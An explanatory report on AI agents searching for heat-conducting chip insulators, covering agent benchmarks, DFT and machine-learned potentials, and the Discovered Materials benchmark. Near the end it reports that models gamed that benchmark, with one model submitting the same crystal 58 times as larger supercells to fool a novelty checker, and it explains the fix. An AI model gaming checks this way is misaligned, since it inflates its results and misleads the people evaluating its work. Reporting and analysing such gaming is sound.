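A language model that chose only the compositions, with randomly generated structures, was 1.2 times as fast as random search, and its proposals were about half as varied. Replacing the random structures with ones from a generative model called Chemeleon made the search 1.7 to 3.9 times as fast as random search, depending on how the strategy chose compositions. When a machine-learned potential also ranked the structures before each query, the search was 6.4 times as fast. That pipeline made about 20 finds in 50 queries, compared with six for random search. A fixed pipeline can therefore achieve a large part of the possible gain by generating good structures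 and ranking them well.

Malik and colleagues found that agents and other adaptive strategies matter more as the number of elements grows and the ranking models become less reliable. This slightly weakens the case for agents at Discovered Materials, because the best heat conductors tend to be simple materials of one or two elements, where a pipeline that takes little compute should do well. But MADE measures only stability, and the company also needs heat conduction, a low dielectric constant and a way to grow the film. An agent's knowledge of the literature could help more with those requirements. The energies in MADE also came from a machine-learned potential, so a strategy that ranks candidates with a similar model may perform better in MADE than it would in a laboratory.

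### How well agents do the calculations

An agent also has to set up each simulation properly and understand the result. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) tests these skills with 94 tasks built from 15 recent studies, including one on boron arsenide. The researchers ran the computationally demanding simulations beforehand. In 30 tasks the agent prepares the inputs for a simulation, in 29 it analyses the finished output, and in 35 it runs a lighter calculation and analyses the result. The benchmark uses fixed rules rather than a language model for grading. An agent passes a task only if it meets every check, and the median task has 12 checks.

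With full instructions, agents built on nine language models passed between 59 and 92 of the 94 tasks (62.8% to 97.9%). GPT-5.6 Sol, which came first in the Discovered Materials benchmark, passed 85 in the researchers' own harness (the software around the model) and 86 in OpenAI's. The choice of harness made almost no difference here, but the tasks were short and each was attempted only once. The 85 passes came from a set of runs that cost $27, or about 29 cents a task, so materials scientists can now hand over their ordinary computing work cheaply, at least one step at a time.

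GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97% of the analysis tasks but only 77% of those that required it to prepare a simulation. This matters in a long search because a badly prepared simulation often runs to the end and returns a believable number. Zhang and colleagues traced more of the failures to scientific mistakes than to misuse of software. They also found that agents overlooked oddities in their own results that an experienced researcher would have noticed.

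They also linked some of the tasks into eight workflows of three or four stages, in which the agent had to run every simulation itself. They then tried both the tasks and the workflows with less guidance on method. Weaker agents did worse with either change, while stronger ones did worse only on long workflows with less guidance. A search for an unknown material is a long task with few instructions, so it resembles the hardest of these conditions, except where the harness supplies the missing guidance.

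### What an agent gains from good data

In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) connected an ordinary coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, to ten years of their group's work. This included Alexandria, an open database of about 15 million quantum calculations, along with a generative model, a machine-learned potential and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. Alexandria contains the dielectric response of about 360,000 crystals, so an agent looking for insulators with a low dielectric constant could begin with a single query.

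In one example, the researchers asked for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had yet tried in a cell and that a laboratory could make. The agent made 45 tool calls in 4 minutes and 20 seconds. Its first choice, SrSnS₂, had suitable properties, but the best reaction for making it released only 0.006 electronvolts per atom. At furnace temperatures, strontium and tin tend to mix at random, which would outweigh so small a gain and probably produce a disordered alloy. The agent instead chose Sr₂ZnP₂, a compound that chemists had made once, in 2011, with half of its zinc sites empty. A model predicted that its band gap, which determines the light a solar cell can absorb, would be 1.63 electronvolts. The researchers later calculated 1.50, which is close enough for the purpose.

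With only web search, the same agent proposed materials that the literature already discusses. The contrast suggests that an agent's value depends heavily on the data it can access, and Alexandria's data are open to anyone. The evidence is thin, however, because Pires and colleagues ran each question only once per set of tools and present the answers as examples rather than statistics. No laboratory had made Sr₂ZnP₂ in the ordered form that the agent proposed, either.

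Tools like their reaction table still need to be used with judgement. When the researchers ranked routes to a compound by the energy released, the ranking did worse than chance at identifying the ingredients chemists use. The most energetic reactions tend to involve reactive metals and peroxides, which chemists avoid handling in air. The researchers use the table to generate possible routes, and the language model, which has access to papers, to rule out the impractical ones.

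### Whether an expert has to stay in the loop

The founders of Discovered Materials think that much of an expert's judgement can be written down. Specialists review what the models propose, and the company turns their comments into rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an answer). A language model then applies the rubrics in the experts' place. The founders expect models to improve against these rubrics until they come close to human experts. They would rather use experiments as the test, but experiments are expensive, and repeating one often gives different results because of small changes that nobody recorded.

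A researcher who had worked on machine learning for synthesis since 2012 replied that, in their experience, only systems that assist an expert succeed. The founders agreed that this described what had worked for them so far. The two sides therefore disagree about how much the expert's role can shrink.

Many materials scientists side with the sceptic for now. *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* ("Will AI that 'finds' new materials replace scientists?"), an article by 詹 (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, reports that some experts consider a good AI roughly equal to a new doctoral student. It can read papers, process data and suggest sensible plans, but it cannot yet judge which directions or odd results are worth pursuing. Discovered Materials divides the work in much the same way, with Ramdas choosing the directions.

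Some evidence from biology points the same way. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria drawn from what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but usually chose the wrong next step. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. This gives the founders' plan some support, since a good rubric is in effect a collection of such hints. But the people who wrote the hints already knew the answer, which nobody yet does when the task is to grow a film of a crystal that has never existed.

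Models under pressure to score well can also game a rubric, as some gamed the company's own benchmark. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, a 2026 survey, argues that the obstacle to autonomous discovery is the missing link between models' separate abilities and better experimental results. Rubrics can probably teach a model to avoid mistakes that experts already recognise, which would save a good deal of laboratory time. But to learn something the experts don't know, the company will need results from its own laboratory, and Sridhar told Fernholz that the laboratory work "cannot be sped up".

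## How simulation tests a material nobody has made

The properties of a perfect crystal depend only on which atoms it contains and where they sit, so a computer can estimate them before anyone has made a sample. One example is AlSiCN, a compound of aluminium, silicon, carbon and nitrogen in equal parts. It is listed in the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, and Li and colleagues found it to be one of the better heat conductors in their search. It contains the same atoms as one unit of aluminium nitride (AlN) and one of silicon carbide (SiC). Ceramics researchers have mixed the two at around 2,000 °C, but the atoms in such mixtures sit largely at random, and probably nobody has made the ordered crystal.

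### Energy, and the competitors

The first check is whether the crystal's energy is low enough, and the usual tool is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation. Following every electron's interaction with every other is impractical for all but the smallest systems. DFT works instead with the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space, and splits the electrons' energy into four parts:

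E = E_kin + E_nuc + E_rep + E_xc

The electrons' energy has four parts: the energy of their motion, their attraction to the nuclei, their average repulsion of one another, and a correction for everything the first three leave out. Programs can compute the first three accurately, but physicists have only approximations for the last. The program starts with a guess at the electron density, calculates how electrons would move in the resulting electric field, uses that to get a new density, and repeats until the density stops changing. It then calculates the force on each atom and can shift the atoms until the forces vanish, a step called relaxation.

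These simulations take a lot of computing. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) reports that DFT accounts for up to 45% of the work on Archer2, a British national supercomputer.

An energy means little until we compare it with the energies of other ways to arrange the same atoms. Relative to the pure elements, AlN has an energy of about −1.6 electronvolts (eV) per atom and SiC about −0.2. Half of the atoms in AlSiCN could go into each, so a mixture of the two averages

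(−1.6 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.9 eV per atom.

Li and colleagues list AlSiCN at 0.04 eV per atom above the best competing mixture, which puts it at about −0.86 eV per atom. The crystal is far more stable than its separate elements, but it would release a little energy by separating into AlN and SiC. On a graph of energy against composition, a line joining those two compounds passes below AlSiCN. The convex hull is the surface that joins all the most stable compounds in this way, and the 0.04 gap is the crystal's "energy above the hull".

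A small energy above the hull is acceptable because atoms in a solid often cannot rearrange at ordinary temperatures. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite but lasts indefinitely. In *Pushing the Pareto front of band gap and permittivity*, Riebesell, Surta and colleagues (2024) discarded candidates more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. They chose this limit because DFT places 90% of the crystals in a large database of known inorganic structures within 0.067 eV per atom of the hull. Li and colleagues allowed 0.2 eV per atom in the main part of their search, to avoid missing higher-energy crystals that might survive. AlSiCN meets both limits.

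The comparison can mislead because it includes only competitors that someone has already computed. If someone finds a more stable one, the hull drops and the candidate's distance from it grows. The risk is larger for unusual combinations of elements, which few people have studied and which searches for new materials tend to explore.

The calculation also applies only at absolute zero, while real crystals form in hot equipment, where heat favours disorder. If aluminium and silicon share one set of sites at random, and carbon and nitrogen share the other, the randomness lowers the free energy by up to 0.06 eV per atom at 1,000 K. That is more than AlSiCN's distance from the hull, although swapping atoms also raises the crystal's energy. So a crystal can pass this check and still form with its atoms in the wrong places.

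### Vibrations, and what an imaginary frequency means

Relaxation stops when the forces on the atoms vanish, but the forces also vanish on a ball balanced at the top of a hill. To find out whether a crystal is in a valley or on a hilltop, the program moves atoms slightly and computes the forces that result. In the simplest case, one atom of mass m moves a distance x and feels a force −kx. It then vibrates with an angular frequency ω given by

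ω² = k / m.

The force pulls the atom back if k is positive and pushes it further away if k is negative. When k is negative, ω² is also negative, so ω is an imaginary number, a multiple of the square root of −1. The equation of motion then describes a displacement that grows exponentially instead of oscillating. The real crystal would change into another structure, which is sometimes a slightly distorted version of the original and sometimes nothing like it.

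A crystal has many patterns of vibration, in which neighbouring atoms may move together or against each other. The program combines the force constants (the k for every pair of atoms) into a matrix and finds ω² for each pattern. A candidate is dynamically stable if no ω² is negative, apart from tiny values caused by numerical noise. The calculation needs a supercell (several unit cells together) because a distortion that repeats every two unit cells cannot appear in a simulation of only one.

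Li and colleagues ran this check on 642,603 structures, and 37% passed, including AlSiCN. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues point out that searches based on DFT often skip the check because it takes a lot of computation, so their lists of "stable" crystals can include some that a small shift of the atoms would destabilize.

A pass means only that the crystal survives small nudges, and the same atoms may have much lower energy in another arrangement. Li and colleagues' list of promising heat conductors includes a form of BC₂N that is dynamically stable but 1.00 eV per atom above the hull, and it would be very surprising if anyone could grow it as a film. The requirements Discovered Materials lists for its benchmark include dynamic stability but no limit on energy above the hull, although the company's software may apply one. The test can also be too strict. Cubic zirconia fails it, with imaginary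 frequencies at absolute zero, but is the stable form of zirconia at very high temperatures, where the atoms' larger movements hold the average structure in place.

### Dielectric constant and stiffness

For the dielectric constant, the program applies a small electric field to the crystal, usually through an extension of DFT called density functional perturbation theory. The response has two parts. The electrons shift around their nuclei almost at once, and then the charged atoms themselves move:

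ε₀ = ε_∞ + (1 / (ε_vac × V)) × Σ S / ω²

Here ε_∞ is the electrons' contribution, ε_vac is the permittivity of empty space and V is the volume of the unit cell. The sum runs over the vibrations, and S measures how much charge each one displaces. Diamond's dielectric constant of 5.7 comes entirely from its electrons, because its atoms are identical and carry no net charge. In aluminium nitride, electrons and vibrations contribute about equally.

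The stiff bonds that help a material conduct heat also raise ω in the formula, which makes the atoms' contribution to the dielectric constant small. The goals of conducting heat well and keeping the dielectric constant low therefore do not directly conflict. AlSiCN's parent compounds have dielectric constants of about 9 and 10, so the crystal probably falls close to the company's limit of 10. An error of a tenth in the calculation would be quite ordinary and could move the result across that limit.

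A dielectric also has to insulate. The usual measure is the band gap, the energy an electron needs to break free and carry current, which DFT does not predict very reliably. Riebesell, Surta and colleagues screened more than 130,000 candidates with machine learning, ran the full dielectric calculation on 2,691 and made two of them in the laboratory. They wanted a high dielectric constant for use in transistors, but the method is the same. CsTaTeO₆ had a calculated band gap of 2.09 eV, but the sample was black, had a measured gap of 1.05 eV and leaked too much current to serve as a dielectric. Bi₂Zr₂O₇ had a calculated gap of 2.96 eV and a measured gap of 2.27 eV, which was still good enough. Both calculated gaps were too large, which was surprising because this version of DFT usually gives gaps that are too small.

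Stiffness is easier to calculate. The program stretches or shears the unit cell by around 1% and computes the resulting stress. Young's modulus is the stress divided by the strain when the crystal is pulled, and the shear modulus is the same ratio for a sideways push. The company asks for a Young's modulus of at least 20 gigapascals and a shear modulus of at least 6. Silicon dioxide has a Young's modulus of about 70, aluminium nitride about 310 and silicon carbide about 450, so this rule mainly removes soft, loosely bonded solids. Very few of those would reach the required thermal conductivity anyway.

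The company describes these limits as a minimum mechanical strength, but a stiff material is not necessarily strong, and stiffness can even harm a film. Suppose a film with a modulus of 300 gigapascals forms on silicon at 370 °C and then cools to 20 °C, shrinking by two parts per million more than the silicon for each degree. The stress in the film is roughly 300 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 350 pascals, or 210 megapascals, and a film half as stiff would have half the stress. Whether the stress makes a film crack or peel depends on the film's thickness, its flaws and how well it sticks to the silicon.

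### Computing thermal conductivity

Thermal conductivity is the hardest of these properties to calculate and the most important one for the company. In most crystals that conduct heat well, it is the sum of what each vibration carries:

κ = (1/V) × Σ C × v² × τ

V is the volume of crystal that the sum covers. C is the heat capacity of one vibration. Quantum mechanics keeps C small for vibrations of very high frequency, which is why diamond at room temperature stores only about a quarter as much heat per atom, for each degree of warming, as it does at very high temperatures. v is the speed at which the vibration's energy moves in the direction of heat flow, and τ is the vibration's lifetime, the average time before it scatters. A phonon moving at 6,000 metres per second with a lifetime of 50 trillionths of a second travels 300 nanometres. The speed appears twice in the formula because it determines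 both how fast the heat moves and how far it travels before the vibration scatters.

The program can calculate C and v from the force constants found in the stability check, but the lifetime requires further calculations. If every force were exactly proportional to displacement, vibrations would pass through one another and a perfect crystal would conduct heat without limit. Vibrations collide because real bonds deviate slightly from that rule, and third-order force constants measure the deviation. To get them, the program displaces atoms in pairs and recomputes all the forces each time. The number of calculations grows quickly as a crystal becomes less symmetrical, and *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications*, a 2026 paper, calls this step a major bottleneck for DFT.

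Small errors in the forces can cause larger errors in κ. Póta, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal Conductivity Predictions with Foundation Atomistic Models*, note that κ varies with the inverse square of the third-order constants. If those constants are 10% too large, κ is about 17% too small, and if the speeds are 10% too low, κ is 19% too small.

For AlSiCN, Li and colleagues calculated thermal conductivities of 317 W/(m·K) in two directions and 275 in the third, far above the company's minimum of 20. These figures are best read as upper estimates because the calculation includes only three-phonon collisions. Four-phonon collisions are usually rarer, but including them lowered the prediction for boron arsenide from 2,240 to about 1,400. Adding them requires fourth-order force constants and many more calculations.

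### Machine-learned potentials

An agent that proposes thousands of crystals a day cannot wait weeks for each result. It needs a machine-learned interatomic potential, a model trained on DFT results that takes the positions of atoms and predicts their energy and the forces on them. Many leading potentials were trained on about 113 million snapshots of 6.6 million materials. Training adjusts the model until its energies, forces and stresses match the DFT values as closely as possible. The model can then replace DFT for relaxing the structure, checking its stability, and calculating its elastic moduli and thermal conductivity. An ordinary potential cannot predict the band gap or the dielectric constant, because its training data do not show how the electrons respond to a field.

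Li and colleagues found that MatterSim, the Microsoft potential they used, calculates thermal conductivity at least 1,000 times as fast as DFT and on average up to 10,000 times as fast, cutting the calculation from weeks to minutes. *MCSA* (2026), which introduces a way of improving such potentials, reports about 1.1 minutes per crystal. At that rate, one machine could handle about 1,300 candidates a day.

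Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard, compares these models with DFT. For stability, each model has to pick out, from about 215,000 crystals, the 15% that lie on or below a known hull. The F1 score combines the share of the model's picks that are right with the share of the stable crystals it finds, and a perfect model scores 1. For thermal conductivity, the leaderboard uses κSRME, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The table gives some results as of late November 2026.

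| Model | Added | F1 for stability | Share of picks that are right | κSRME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT (first overall) | October 2026 | 0.935 | 93% | 0.081 |
| Prophet-OAME-MBD (best on heat) | September 2026 | 0.928 | 93% | 0.065 |
| MatterSim v1 5M | December 2024 | 0.862 | 90% | 0.575 |
| eqV2 M | October 2024 | 0.917 | 92% | 1.771 |
| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 0.669 | 58% | 0.682 |

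The first-placed model predicts stability very well. It finds about 94% of the stable crystals and wrongly labels only about 1.3% of the unstable ones as stable. But if only one candidate in a hundred were stable, 57% of the crystals it labelled stable would be unstable. Its average error is 0.017 eV per atom, so it would usually place AlSiCN on the correct side of the hull but could easily misjudge a crystal only 0.01 eV per atom from it. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues also found that the models they tested were biased towards calling unstable crystals stable. They suspected that the training data contained too few high-energy structures, and newer datasets include more of them.

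### Whether the potentials get heat right

The heat scores come from work by Póta and colleagues at Cambridge and Columbia, which had appeared in *Nature Communications* by the time Columbia's engineering school presented it in September 2026. They compared five potentials with DFT on 103 two-element crystals. ORB-v1 was the best at judging stability but the worst at predicting heat conduction, with a κSRME of 1.786. MACE-MP-0 ranked third on stability and first on heat conduction, but its predicted conductivity was within a factor of two of the DFT value for only 69% of the crystals.

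A potential can also get the right conductivity by accident. Suppose that in DFT one vibration carries 60 W/(m·K) and another carries 40, while a potential gives 40 and 60. Both totals are 100. κSRME catches the error because it compares the vibrations one at a time:

κSRME = 2 × Σ |K_ML − K_DFT| / (κ_ML + κ_DFT)

where K is the contribution of a single vibration. In this example it is 2 × (20 + 20) / 200, or 0.4. Póta and colleagues found such a cancellation in beryllium telluride. Michele Simoncelli, who led the work, described the problem to Neff (2026), in *AI for Materials Needs to Be More Physics-Aware*, as "apparently sensible predictions, but for the wrong reasons". It is a practical problem for a search, since errors that happen to cancel in one crystal may add up in the next one the agent tries.

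A model can predict energies well but heat conduction badly because conductivity depends on how the forces change when atoms move by a few hundredths of their width. A small bump in the model's energy surface hardly affects the energy but can ruin the third-order constants. On the leaderboard, all four models that predict forces directly, instead of calculating them as the slope of the energy, have a κSRME between 1.68 and 1.77. One of them is eqV2 M, which is in the table. Training on vibrations helps. *PFT* (2026) fine-tuned potentials on phonon data, and on the leaderboard this lowers the κSRME of a small model called Nequix from 0.446 to 0.307 with almost no change in its stability score.

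The field has moved fast. The error in the total conductivity can never exceed κSRME, so the best current models differ from DFT by about 7% or less on average. Li and colleagues reported an average error of 39% for MatterSim on their own test set. A 39% error hardly matters for a crystal with a computed κ of 300, but it could change whether one at 22 meets a pass mark of 20.

These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy on new materials. All 103 test crystals have two elements and one of three simple structures, and an agent looking for new materials will often propose more complicated ones. Most potentials also ignore forces between atoms more than about 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres) apart, which leaves out part of the long-range electric force in crystals with charged atoms. Póta and colleagues found that this barely affected κ in their test set, but it could matter where high-frequency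 vibrations carry much of the heat. Broader reference data are on the way. The University of Tokyo's *Development of an international, large-scale database of thermal conductivity* (2026) describes DFT results for more than 6,800 inorganic crystals.

A general potential can be corrected for a serious candidate with little extra computation. MACE-MP-0 was wrong by about a factor of two for lithium bromide. After Póta and colleagues trained it further on three DFT snapshots of that material, it agreed with DFT to within 2%, and with experiments to within their uncertainty. A company could sensibly screen with a general potential, then train it further in this way for every crystal it plans to make. Discovered Materials describes its benchmark candidates as "verified by DFT", which could mean anything from one energy calculation to a full conductivity calculation, and these require vastly different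 amounts of computation.

### From a perfect crystal to a real film

Even a flawless calculation of this kind describes an infinite crystal with every atom in its place. Real crystals have missing atoms and impurities, which scatter phonons. In aluminium nitride, an oxygen content of around 1% can cut thermal conductivity by half or more. Researchers can put a defect into a supercell and compute its effect, but they first need to know which defects will form and how many, which depends on how the film is grown.

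Grain boundaries often reduce conductivity more. In *Phonon-Mediated Thermal Transport in Nanocrystalline Silicon Using Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Rezgui, Coll Benejam and colleagues (2026) cite a drop in silicon's conductivity from about 148 W/(m·K) in a single crystal to about 10 with grains around 100 nanometres across. At that rate, each boundary resists heat about as much as 1.4 micrometres of single-crystal silicon. A candidate that lost the same proportion would need a computed κ of about 300 to reach 20 as a film, and AlSiCN would only just reach 20.

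Machine-learned potentials can help here too, because they can handle far more atoms than DFT. Rezgui and colleagues simulated boundaries between tilted silicon grains in a box of 3,189 atoms. Their two machine-learned potentials reproduced the measured conductivity of bulk silicon well, while two older, hand-built ones overestimated both phonon lifetimes and conductivity. The resistance of the boundary depended on its roughness and on the choice of potential. But the machine-learned potentials were trained specifically for silicon, one of the most thoroughly studied materials, whereas nobody knows what the grain boundaries of a new compound look like.

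Disorder within the grains can reduce conductivity even more. Li and colleagues list an ordered crystal of silicon and germanium with a κ of 150, only 0.02 eV per atom above the hull. But the silicon-germanium that manufacturers grow has its atoms arranged at random, and at equal proportions its κ is below 10. AlSiCN could well have the same problem, since the known mixtures of its parent compounds are disordered. Earlier papers had proposed an ordered structure for Bi₂Zr₂O₇, one of the two materials that Riebesell, Surta and colleagues made, but the purest samples fitted a disordered one, in which bismuth and zirconium share the same sites. The contacts between a film and its neighbours also add resistance, which none of the checks on a single crystal includes.

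The most serious difficulty is that the film may not be crystalline. The founders of Discovered Materials say people in industry keep telling them that "crystallinity is a pipe dream" and that most materials will be amorphous, with no repeating pattern, or perhaps quasicrystalline, with an ordered pattern that never repeats. They left amorphous materials out of the benchmark because all but a few conduct less than 2 to 3 W/(m·K).

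If industry is right, most of the differences that the search measures would disappear in production. In an amorphous solid, disorder stops phonons within about a nanometre, however long they last in the crystal. Thermal conductivity can be estimated with the rough formula κ ≈ ⅓ × C × v × ℓ, where C is heat capacity, v is phonon speed and ℓ is mean free path. Aluminium nitride has a heat capacity of about 2.4 million joules per cubic metre per degree, and its phonons move at roughly 7,000 metres per second. With a mean free path of 0.6 nanometres, as in silicon dioxide, its conductivity would be about 3 watts per metre per degree. Diamond, whose phonons are faster, would reach about 5. The two materials differ by a factor of seven as crystals but would be within a factor of two of each other as amorphous films, so an agent that selected for long phonon lifetimes would have optimised a property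 the finished film lacks.

The industry view is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. Sputtered aluminium nitride forms small crystals at low temperature and keeps a useful part of its conductivity. Simple compounds with strong bonds seem most likely to do the same, and a complicated new crystal with four elements seems less likely to. A search could account for this by favouring structures that form easily over those with the highest computed κ.

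The company could also look for good amorphous films directly. A film with a κ of 3 would fail its benchmark but would conduct heat fifteen times as well as a porous insulator with a κ of 0.2. In the simplified twelve-tier stack, one micrometre of this film per tier would add about 14 degrees, compared with 207 for the porous insulator. That would be a large improvement if the dielectric constant stayed low enough. To simulate such a film, a program has to melt and cool a box of hundreds or thousands of atoms. The simulated cooling is billions of times faster than cooling in a factory, so the result may have the wrong structure. The founders say that machine-learned potentials have made such large calculations practical but may not be accurate enough for them for a while.

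## What the company's benchmark found, and how models cheated in it

Discovered Materials released Material Discovery Bench in August 2026, alongside its funding news, to measure how many new heat-conducting insulators an AI model can find in one long run. Unlike most tests of AI models, it has no answer key, because nobody knows in advance which crystals will turn out well. Software has to judge each submission as it arrives. This makes the test more like real research, but it also lets a model raise its score by exploiting gaps in the software, as two of Anthropic's models did.

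### The task and the pass marks

Every model has the same task, to find an insulator that could carry heat out of a 3D chip. When a crystal does well in the simulations, the model submits it with its properties and a recipe for growing it as a film. The founders say that a single proposal takes little time, and that models spend most of each eight-hour run using the tools repeatedly to find candidates worth submitting. Experts from industry and academia helped build the benchmark, according to 中央社's *Discovered Materials完成900萬美元種子輪融資，加速半導體晶片新材料的應用* (2026), the Chinese version of the company's press release.

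A submission counts as a find only if the crystal is new and meets all of these marks at once:

- a thermal conductivity κ above 20 W/(m·K)
- a dielectric constant ε₀ below 10
- a Young's modulus of at least 20 gigapascals and a shear modulus of at least 6
- dynamic stability.

Under these thresholds, a crystal with a κ of 21 and a dielectric constant of 9.9 counts as much as one with a κ of 600 and a dielectric constant of 4, although the second would be far more useful. A crystal with a κ of 300 and a dielectric constant of 10.1 does not count at all. Diamond and aluminium nitride would meet every threshold and fail only because they are already known.

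The marks leave out several properties that a chipmaker would want to know early, such as how much the crystal expands when heated. HostZealot writes that the company's platform also considers manufacturing conditions and lattice compatibility, meaning how well the spacing of a crystal's atoms matches that of the surface underneath. The published marks don't include lattice compatibility, and they cover manufacturing conditions only through the recipe, which a separate grader assesses.

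The benchmark also lacks a fixed budget and a baseline, both of which Malik and colleagues built into MADE. One run can use more than three times as many tokens as another, and the company has published no score for random search or for a fixed pipeline without a language model.

### The August 2026 scores

All seven models found crystals that passed. The table gives the company's scores and, for the four models where the company has published it, the number of novel submissions whose recipes it graded. The last column is calculated by dividing the submissions by the score. It shows how many runs a model would have needed if every novel submission had counted as a find.

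| Model | Developer | Materials per run, August 2026 | Novel submissions | Implied runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 4.0 | 80 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 3.4 | 222 | about 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 3.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 2.8 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.0 | 43 | about 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1.7 | 160 | about 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 1.3 | – | – |

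Each run used 30 to 100 million tokens, which works out to 7.5 to 25 million per find for GPT-5.6 Sol and 23 to 77 million for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The scores are hard to reconcile with the totals. The four models' submissions add up to 505, which seems to be the source of the company's figure of more than 500 new materials. But Discovered Materials has not published the number of runs. The last column suggests either that it ran Opus 5 and Fable 5 several times as often as the others or that many of their submissions did not count. If every model had 20 runs, Opus 5 made about 68 finds among its 222 novel submissions and Fable 5 about 34 among its 160. In that case, fewer than half of the 505 would meet all the pass marks, and calling them all discoveries would be an overstatement. Alternatively, the totals may include development runs that the company left out of the averages.

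With twenty runs each, the remaining three models would have made about 140 finds in total, none of which are among the 505. But the leaderboard lists zero plausible recipes for each of the three, so the company presumably graded their recipes too.

It is also unclear how the company counts a crystal that turns up in more than one run. Runs with the same instructions should often find the same crystals. But GPT-5.6 Sol's 80 novel submissions are exactly 20 times its score, which is the total it would reach if it had 20 runs and no repeats. Perhaps each run receives a list of what the earlier ones found. If not, some of the finds behind the averages may be repeats.

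Small gaps in the table could be luck. If finds occur independently, an average of 4.0 over 20 runs has a standard error of √(4.0/20), or about 0.45. Opus 5's average has a similar standard error, so a lead of 0.6 is about as large as the chance variation in the difference. The gap of 2.7 between first and last place is far too large to be explained by chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result of 4.0 materials in eight hours is hard to judge without a baseline. One baseline would be a fixed pipeline that takes crystals from a sensible list and calculates the thermal conductivity of each. At 1.1 minutes per crystal, the speed reported for one recent machine-learned potential, a single machine would process about 436 in eight hours. If only 1% of them passed every mark, the pipeline would find about four, as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1% is only an illustration, and the dielectric calculation would take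 extra time. The company could run this comparison with tools it already has, and it would show how much the language model contributes.

The company has published no scores for the newer models that have since replaced most of the seven. When it next reported on frontier models, in November 2026, it had given them five open research problems instead of the benchmark. Schock (2026), in *1 Mio. Dollar für fünf ungelöste Materialprobleme der KI*, notes that there are no published results for individual models on those problems.

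OpenAI's first place in August may not have lasted. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led *GDPx*, a benchmark from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, with a score of 12.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 9.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 8.4. These scores are weak evidence about materials, because they combine 206 tasks in 11 fields, only one of which is materials science.

### What counts as new

Discovered Materials describes its finds as "previously unknown materials", but its test for novelty is weaker. According to EconoTimes, the benchmark counts a material as new if there is no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions. The founders define it slightly differently, as anything nobody has made as a thin film before, and add that the finds are usually crystal structures not reported in the literature.

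These definitions can give different answers. A compound that chemists have made as a powder for a century would count as new under both if nobody had grown a film of it. A film that only grows at 900 °C would fail the founders' definition, but might pass EconoTimes's if the specified conditions are cooler. AlSiCN would be new under either, even though a public database lists it and Li, Chen and colleagues published its thermal conductivity in 2025. A model could therefore earn credit for a discovery by reading a list of promising heat conductors and submitting one.

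The weaker test is defensible because a chipmaker needs a film, and a known compound that nobody has thought of depositing could be worth as much to it as an unknown one. The known compound may be worth more, since chemists already know something about how to make it. But the phrase "previously unknown" suggests that a model can invent a material, and passing this test is only weak evidence of that.

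It also depends on searching for reports that may not exist. Databases of known crystal structures are large and fairly well organised, but reports of film deposition are scattered through decades of papers and patents, often under different names for the same compound. Finding no report could mean that nobody has grown the film or that the search missed the paper.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, handled the question more openly when it published its own materials. Its *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates* (2026) presents two magnets found by a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents. It describes one as a newly designed compound and the other as a material first made in 1999, and it includes the calculations, the code and a list of known caveats. A similar label on each of the 505 submissions would let readers tell new compounds from old ones in a new form.

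A blind test would avoid part of the problem. In CASP, a long-running biology contest, teams predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have determined but not yet published, so no team can have read the answers. When the founders presented their work, one scientist asked whether they had done anything similar for materials. Laboratories could hold back the results of recent film experiments and ask models which crystals had grown well. This would rule out answers copied from the literature and score predictions against real films, though it would not measure whether a model can find something entirely new.

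### One crystal submitted 58 times

In one of the earlier runs, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times, each time as a larger supercell. The company labels the material HC, presumably a crystal with one hydrogen atom for each carbon atom. The novelty checker accepted the submissions because it only checked whether the unit cell was unique.

A one-dimensional example shows why a larger block can look new. In a chain of alternating aluminium and nitrogen atoms spaced 2 ångströms (Å) apart, the shortest repeating block is 4 Å long and contains one atom of each kind. A block twice as long describes the same chain. The table gives positions as fractions of the block's length.

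| Block | Length | Aluminium atoms at | Nitrogen atoms at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 4 Å | 0 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | 8 Å | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

A checker that compares lengths, numbers of atoms and positions finds that every entry differs, and reports a new crystal.

The remedy is to reduce every submission to its primitive cell, the smallest block that still generates the whole crystal. A program shifts the pattern by a fraction of the block's length and checks whether it lands on itself. If the doubled block shifts by half its length, the aluminium atom at 0 moves to 0.5, and the one at 0.5 moves to 1, which is equivalent to 0 because the pattern repeats. The two nitrogen atoms also swap places. Every atom has landed on another of the same element, so half of the block is enough. The program discards the other half, obtains a 4 Å block with aluminium at 0 and nitrogen at 0.5,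 and finds the match. Shifting the doubled block by a quarter of its length fails because aluminium lands on nitrogen.

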